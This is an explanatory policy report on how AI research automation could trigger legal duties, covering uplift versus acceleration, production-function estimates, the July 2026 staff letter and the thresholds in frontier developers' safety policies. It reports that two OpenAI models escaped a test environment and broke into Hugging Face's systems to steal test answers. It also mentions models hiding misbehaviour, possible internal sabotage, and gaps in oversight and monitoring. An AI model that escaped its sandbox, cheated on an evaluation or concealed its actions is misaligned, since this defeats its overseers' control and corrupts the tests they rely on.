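# AI research automation as a trigger for legal obligations

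## What AI research automation is and what a trigger consists of

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. During 2026 it became routine at the frontier companies, the handful of firms that build the most capable models. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code added to its codebase (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

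A trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once someone finds that a stated condition holds. For example, reservoir operators must open the gates when the water reaches a marked height. Some researchers and company employees want a similar rule for AI research, which might impose a duty to spend more on safety work or to slow down. But there is no agreed measure of AI research automation comparable to a reservoir's water gauge.

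### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. These stages roughly follow an earlier interview study, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*.

AI contributes least to choosing research ideas. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) produced between January and August 2026. People there set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They may do so as much out of habit as because AI can't. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks,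 in some cases more accurately than human experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. Two people is a small comparison group, and IFP calls the evidence on "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth trying, less clear than the evidence on engineering.

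Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets, and AI has automated this part of research the most. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work at OpenAI in January 2026, and it has grown since.

Researchers may have to spread an experiment over many machines and watch for signs of failure. In March, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI helped with this. By November, OpenAI had estimated that agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Attendance fell during the year at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team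 stopped holding them.

In analysis, AI systems draw charts and find patterns across runs. Published numbers on this stage are scarce.

Measuring what share of AI research AI does requires a more detailed list of tasks than the four stages provide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made a first attempt at such a list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). (O\*NET is the database of job tasks that economists use to track automation in the US.) Epoch AI split the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, which the list would miss completely.

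### Capability, use and acceleration

In arguments about AI research, "automation" can refer to three things that can change independently. Capability is what models could do if someone asked them to. Use is what a company actually has them do. Acceleration is how much faster AI improves as a result.

Researchers measure capability with tests, but a high score does not guarantee that anyone will use the AI system or that it will speed up research. Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue, and it is unclear how well a score predicts performance in a real company with its own tools and habits.

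Use is easier to count but harder to interpret. Until June 2026, OpenAI's research organisation got fewer working hours from agents than from people. By mid-August it was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents still needed a lot of steering, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI had in effect quadrupled its research staff. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

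The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The acceleration factor is how many times faster capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates it at about two for well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

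Anthropic's engineers, meanwhile, were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That eightfold rise in code went with something like a twofold rise in the pace of progress, though the comparison is rough because the two baselines differ. OpenAI gives a reason to expect such a gap. As agents speed up some steps, the steps hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and hold back the rest, and the supply of computing power ("compute") also limits progress.

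### Why people want a duty at this point, and why others doubt it

One worry is that dangerous capabilities will arrive before the defences against them. AI could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research will be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, for example, researchers cannot easily tell whether a safety technique worked. Governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and faster AI research does not make them respond any faster. IFP's most alarming scenario starts from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. IFP asks what would happen if advances of that size came every week or every day.

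The other worry is that people will oversee less of the work. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and decisions per day for someone to review, while companies may keep fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. There is little data on which effect is larger.

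An example of the second worry came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. The models were taking a test rather than doing research, so the incident is evidence of weak monitoring but provides little evidence about acceleration. Still, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

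Some doubt that automating AI research speeds up AI progress. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speed-up in capabilities, although Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. METR later estimated a speed-up of about two times, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. IFP says even full automation might only sustain the current trend, because progress may run short of data or stay weak where answers are hard to check.

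Slowing down also has drawbacks. It could delay the new medicines and faster growth that more capable AI might bring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A country that slows down alone may also let China take the lead.

Doubt about whether progress will speed up is, if anything, a reason to prefer a trigger to an immediate limit, because a duty that applies only after a speedup imposes little burden if none happens. For this reason, IFP hopes that concrete thresholds could let people with very different forecasts agree on one rule. The argument works only if the duty isn't triggered by mistake, and it doesn't answer people who object to the duty itself.

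### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints it with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, rather than stopping their advance.

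Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. By one count on the evening of publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

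The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for how to do it. Critics objected from opposite sides. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints of regulatory capture and naivety about China, along with the objection that the companies could stop on their own. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the text greatly understated the danger.

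The more practical problem for anyone drafting a law is that the letter specifies neither a measure of automation nor a level at which pacing would begin. IFP observes that the request could cover many different policies.

### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger has seven parts: the quantity, the baseline, the threshold, the standard of evidence, the decision-maker, the duty and the exit condition. If a legislator turned the letter into the sentence "duty X applies when Y doubles," it would specify only the threshold.

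Whether the rule is triggered depends on which quantity is chosen as Y, even within one company in one year. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at list prices. Between September and October 2026, that value rose 105% for researchers at the 90th percentile, which would have triggered the rule within a month, and 62% for the median researcher, which would not have. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help exactly doubled over seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of these increases may have little to do with better research. OpenAI cautions that a move to more expensive models can raise the value of agent use, and that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

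A rule that applies when a company's pace "doubles" needs a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which AP (2026) shortened to "a year ago". If the law used a fixed period, a company that doubled its pace and kept it there would stay above the threshold permanently. If it used the previous year, the same company's ratio would return to one after twelve months and the duty would lapse, even though the company had not slowed down. A third option is to compare the company with a hypothetical version of itself that has no AI help. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed at Anthropic, as METR tentatively thinks, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, which is less than double, so the rule would not apply.

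A threshold has to suit the quantity it applies to. A success rate of 46% can double only once, to 92%, because it can't exceed 100%. By the figure IFP uses, the length of software task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, so a rule triggered by each doubling would be triggered once or twice a year even if progress didn't accelerate. Doubling is a more natural threshold for the pace of progress, and Anthropic's safety policy uses it that way. A threshold can also be a description, such as a 5 on Epoch AI's scale for every task on a list.

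The standard of evidence determines how sure someone must be that a threshold has been crossed. METR's central estimate of two meets a doubling threshold, but the bottom of its range, 1.1, is far below it, so a rule that required proof under every reasonable analysis would not have been triggered in November 2026. If the rule required only that a crossing be plausible, it might have been triggered in July, because METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

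A trigger also needs someone to decide whether it has been met. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought a model might have reached that tier, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether one had. The experts had no power to decide the matter, so their view did not trigger the pause.

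The duty, X, needs an amount and a scope. It might be a safety allocation duty, which requires a stated share of compute, staff or money to go to safety work, or some form of pacing, which IFP would design to move resources out of the riskiest research. If the duty covers only a single model, it may mostly shift work to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on one class of models, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

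The last part of a trigger is an exit condition, which determines when the obligations end. The simplest condition is that Y falls back below the threshold, but that may never happen, because a company that has learned to do research twice as fast will not unlearn it. A condition tied to safety makes more sense. When OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident, it tightened its test environments and widened its monitoring, then resumed some of the work about two weeks later. OpenAI set that condition itself and decided when it had met it. Without any exit condition, a company has a strong reason to fight the original finding, because nothing it does afterwards can end the obligations.

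With all seven parts, the legislator's sentence would become roughly this rule: a developer must give a fifth of its research compute to safety work once an outside evaluator finds, on its central estimate, that the developer's models have improved at least twice as fast over the past six months as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The developer must keep doing so until the same evaluator finds that the developer can monitor all the work its agents do. The one-fifth share and the six-month period are arbitrary, and a company that did not exist in 2024 has no baseline.

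## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

On simple assumptions, if AI lets a company's researchers work twice as fast, the company's models improve only about 1.2 times as fast, and for the models to improve twice as fast, the researchers would have to work about nine times as fast. A legal threshold of "2x" is therefore much harder to reach if it refers to the acceleration factor (how many times faster models improve) than if it refers to uplift (how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it).

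AI progress speeds up less than researchers do because their labour is only one input to better algorithms, which are only one input to better models.

### What a doubled pace requires

Effective compute is the compute used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company finds algorithms that need only a third as much compute for the same result, it triples its effective compute without adding any chips.

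Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means making two such years of progress in a single year, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Suppose the company can't get chips any faster than before, so compute still grows threefold. Algorithmic efficiency then has to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. In the baseline year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple once. A year at double the pace requires four triplings in total, and compute still accounts for only one, so algorithmic efficiency has to triple three times. Measured in triplings, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

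The even split between compute and algorithms is only an example. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms, in which case algorithms need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Nobody knows the split well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress nearly tenfold. Some inventions also bring large gains only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019 that did little for the small models of the time and became important as models grew. That gain is hard to divide between the algorithm and the compute.

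### From labour to algorithms

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs like these with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$R = L^{a} \times C^{b}$$

Here R is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, each as a multiple of what it would be without AI help. The exponents a and b set how strongly R depends on L and C. If they sum to one, doubling both L and C doubles R.

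If both exponents are one half and experiment compute stays on its old path (C = 1), tripling the speed of algorithmic progress requires L = 9, since the square root of L must be 3.

An uplift of 2 multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. In Anthropic's example, algorithms account for half of progress, and the other half, from training compute, does not speed up. The overall pace is therefore 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.5, or about 1.2 times the baseline. At that pace, effective compute grows about 14-fold in the year instead of 9-fold, well short of the 81-fold growth that doubling the pace would produce.

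Labour in this formula means speed, not headcount. Redwood Research distinguishes serial uplift, which is as useful as having everyone work X times faster at everything (including meetings and thinking), from parallel uplift, which is as useful as having X times as many staff. Parallel uplift is worth much less for the same X. The share of work AI does is a third quantity. An AI that does 90% of the work may be worth far less than a tenfold serial uplift, even though it leaves only a tenth of the work for people.

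### Cotra's estimate of tenfold uplift

The same reasoning can turn a measured acceleration into an estimate of uplift. After METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much faster the company's researchers had become in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

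She first estimates that a doubled pace of overall progress implies that algorithms are improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and squares the range to get an uplift of 4 to 9.

Finally, Cotra argues that once progress speeds up, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept up by hiring more people and buying more compute. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster, but hiring continues at about its old rate. Cotra concludes that after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic staff have informally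 put it at about 12.

A hypothetical figure shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each tripling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one require 20% more research input. A year at the doubled pace contains two more algorithmic triplings than a baseline year, so by the end of it, keeping up that pace takes 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as much research input as it otherwise would. Labour has to supply all of this increase, and research input grows only with the square root of labour, so the required uplift rises by a factor of 1.44 squared, from 9 to about 19. No fixed level of uplift therefore corresponds to a doubled pace for long. If a legislator used a ninefold uplift as a stand-in for doubling, the threshold would become too sensitive within months.

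### How the answer moves with the exponents

If s is the share of baseline progress that comes from algorithms, the overall pace is s × L^a + (1 − s). The table applies this formula with experiment compute following its previous trend, and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Labour exponent | Uplift that doubles the pace, if algorithms are half of progress | The same, if algorithms are two thirds | Pace at an uplift of 2, if algorithms are half | The same, if algorithms are two thirds |
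|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.31 | 1.42 |

In every row, an uplift of 2 raises the pace by less than 50%. The uplift needed to double the pace ranges from about 4 to about 39, depending on the row, and the evidence for choosing a row is weak. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes its exponent of 0.7 from labour's share of research spending in US data. Those data cover all kinds of research, and AI companies probably spend an unusually large share on compute, which suggests a lower exponent. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

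This was already disputed in April 2026. Anthropic had written that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. A staff survey had put the observed uplift at about 4, so doubling would take an uplift of about 40. Redwood Research was very sceptical. By its own constants, doubling takes an uplift of 5.3, and in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project it takes about 8. A real uplift of 4 would already raise the pace about 1.75 times. Anthropic's figure is possible, since the top row of the table gives 39, but only with the lowest exponent that Redwood Research considers plausible. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its model or let a third party review it, which seems reasonable for a number used to judge whether a safety threshold is near.

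### Whether compute holds research back

A Cobb-Douglas function generously assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Researchers can do this to some extent, by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. A Leontief function assumes that labour can't replace compute at all. Every unit of research needs fixed amounts of both, so the scarcer input limits output. If experiment compute is already the scarcer input, even a 100-fold uplift in researcher productivity adds nothing.

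Between the extremes, economists use functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity is 0 in the Leontief case and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and above 1 the inputs replace each other easily. If the elasticity is below 1, labour alone can speed up research only up to a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the ceilings for inputs of equal weight. At an elasticity of 0.5, algorithmic progress can go at most twice as fast. At about 0.71, a value that Epoch AI has used, the ceiling is about 6 times as fast, and at 0.87 it is about 100 times.

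These ceilings greatly affect Anthropic's example, in which algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.71, the required uplift rises from 9 to about 22. With an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift is enough, and the overall pace never exceeds 1.5 times the baseline.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it, as companies do when one input can replace the other. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

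But models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be close in size to the best current models. The price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The data are 27 yearly observations that end before AI agents did much research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

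Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint even with abundant AI labour. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a counterargument, based on a hypothetical company with the same total compute as today's leaders but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The inference is weaker than it looks, because losing labour can hurt more than gaining it helps. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth leaves less than a fifth of the output, while multiplying labour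 by ten raises output by only about 80%.

Tasks that only people can do may also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done. Cheaper AI adds labour to the tasks AI can already do, and more capable AI reduces the share of tasks left to people. An exponent that fits today's models may therefore not fit later ones.

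Even full automation of AI research would have an uncertain effect on the pace of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that it would make algorithmic progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the speedup were at the bottom of that range and algorithms supplied half of AI progress, AI could take over all of the research without triggering a rule that requires the overall pace to double.

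### What a rise in code output implies

Bottlenecks can also arise within a single researcher's job, because coding is only part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company's eightfold rise in code output, a figure for the second quarter of 2026, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked how much extra research that rise in code could represent, though Kwa's colleagues partly disagree with the analysis.

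Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and half on everything else, and each piece of research needs fixed amounts of both (a Leontief production function). If AI makes coding instantaneous, the researcher can spend all their time on everything else and finish twice as much research. That research needs only twice as much code, so even an eightfold rise in code would at most double research output.

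Kwa draws the opposite conclusion from the result. Researchers who spend their time well wouldn't write code that adds nothing, so an eightfold rise in code is evidence against a strict bottleneck. With a Cobb-Douglas function and researchers spending half their time on coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes with the elasticity, which measures how easily code and other work substitute for each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the eightfold rise implies that AI makes coding 23 times faster and that researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, for an uplift of 2.75. At an elasticity of 3, coding is only 4.2 times faster but takes up 95% of their time, for an uplift of 3.07.

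All of this depends on the new code being as useful as the old, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough correction for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4. Uplift falls to about 2 when he also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a new statistical analysis for one sanity check, or code more than they should because it has become fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring uplift below 2, and he estimates uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5.

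By that estimate, a rule with a 2x uplift threshold would have been triggered by July 2026. Yet an uplift of 2.5 multiplies the overall pace of progress by only about 1.3 with equal exponents and an even split, or 1.4 with Redwood Research's constants. Kwa's own conversion gives a lower uplift for doubling, about 3.5, but that doubles only the speed of research and excludes the progress that comes from larger training runs.

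An uplift of 2.5 in the second quarter is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's 10 in November. Uplift may have risen very fast, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Another explanation, which Tadepalli (2026) suggests in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times their previous trend, research goes 2.5 times as fast. With algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, the overall pace then doubles without a tenfold uplift. Tadepalli calculates that AI in this case accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's tentative 80%. A rule that counted only AI's direct contribution might not be triggered, even though the faster researchers would be the reason the company had bought the extra compute.

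## Thresholds in developers' own safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a trigger for AI research automation into their own safety policies. Anthropic's applies mainly when the pace of AI progress doubles. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a lower level, High, and an upper level, Critical, which corresponds to roughly a fivefold increase in that pace. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold.

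| Part of the trigger | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Ability to replace research staff, or pace of AI progress | High: help to researchers. Critical: research ability, or time needed for a new model generation | Ability to automate research, or pace of AI progress |
| Baseline | Cost of the staff; for pace, both the expected and the fastest past pace without much AI help | 2024 | Cost of a human team; historical pace |
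| Threshold | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or new generations in a fifth of the time for several months | Automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost, or substantially faster progress |
| Evidence | For pace, an observed or expected doubling, with automation a plausible cause | Test results and overall judgement | Test results and the company's assessment |
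| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Duty | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay in two scenarios | High: tighter security. Critical: halt development | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Exit condition | Delay ends when Anthropic can make its safety case or match careful rivals, or loses its lead | Halt ends once OpenAI has adequate safeguards | Approval of the safety case |

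### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under the company's May 2025 policy, a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, required a "dramatic acceleration," meaning that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had to grow as much in one year as it had in two years, on average, between early 2018 and early 2024.

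Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in training compute by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run. Over two years, that is 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. The threshold should have been about 550-fold if the true gain was twofold, or about 2,200-fold if it was fourfold.

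If Anthropic could not show that a model fell short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out had become harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

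Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold, whose main purpose had been to guard against AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Anthropic moved that danger to a separate rule for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. For research automation it kept a single threshold, reached when a model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. No research threshold therefore applies at an intermediate stage, such as when AI can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic has written that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible, but version 3.4 still has none.

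Readers noticed that the new definition could mean either that AI doubles the pace of progress or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Anthropic described this as a minor clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. Under the simple assumptions of the previous section, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about a fifth.

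### The two routes in version 3.4

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is much harder to meet than the entry-level threshold of 2025, because AI would also have to do the senior jobs, including choosing which ideas to pursue. This route is useful because full automation might not double the pace of progress, so a rule based only on acceleration could miss it.

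The second route, the doubling, applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the higher of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The second is the fastest rate it has actually seen without them, over at least three generations of models.

Suppose the fastest past pace of progress without AI help was 1, but today it would be only 0.5 without AI because ideas have become harder to find. If AI brings the pace back up to 1, it has doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic revised the definition in July mainly to settle this case. It reasons that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up.

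Comparing a company's pace with its expected rate also avoids crediting AI with a speed-up that came from chips. Suppose a company buys so many chips that it would reach 1.5 times its past pace without AI, and with AI it reaches 2.1 times. That is more than double the past pace but only 1.4 times what the company would have managed without AI, so the threshold is again not met.

METR's findings show how demanding the pair of baselines can be. By its figures, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so doubling it would take a pace of 2.4, and the observed speed-up of about two falls short. Because the threshold uses the word "expect", a company can still meet it, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had, relying on expected rather than observed progress.

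It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, so a one-off speed-up that then levelled out might not count, however large. "Plausible" is a low standard of evidence, which makes sense for a warning. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI or whether the acceleration will continue, and the test depends on both. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" (AI that keeps improving AI), and Anthropic acknowledges that it has been difficult to put into measurable terms.

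In another change that received less attention, version 3.4 refers to overall AI capabilities without specifying whose, whereas the 2025 definition counted the world's most capable model, whoever made it. This could determine whether the threshold is met, because METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models. A company that pulls ahead of its rivals could double its own pace of progress while the frontier as a whole speeds up much less.

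### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. If an assistant adds about as much labour as a second employee, the uplift is at most twofold. A model would therefore reach High well before Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace.

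The Critical level means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a new generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

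Under the square-root relationship between labour and research speed from the previous section, doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of about 6 to 9, while a fivefold pace requires about 50 to 80. Critics argue that a fivefold threshold comes too late to be useful, though the leading indicator could in principle apply earlier.

OpenAI's framework does not define the main terms of either indicator: how many months "several" is, how to tell that two generational improvements are equivalent, and what a research agent has to do to count as superhuman. Testing for self-improvement has concentrated on the lower level, High. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, lists Critical-level tests for biology and cybersecurity, but only High-level tests and unspecified "additional informational assessments" for self-improvement.

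OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the company's three new models reached the High level in July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at the High level for self-improvement that OpenAI released to the public, while the related model GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting this but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

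Google DeepMind sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The acceleration level is a lagging indicator, because the speed-up must already have happened. The automation level resembles Anthropic's first route, but it applies to a single team rather than a whole research staff, and its cost limit is stricter.

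### What crossing a threshold obliges a company to do

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its 2025 policy required the ASL-3 security standard for any model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. This standard is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. For such a model, Anthropic also had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. The policy's upper threshold required protection against government-backed thieves.

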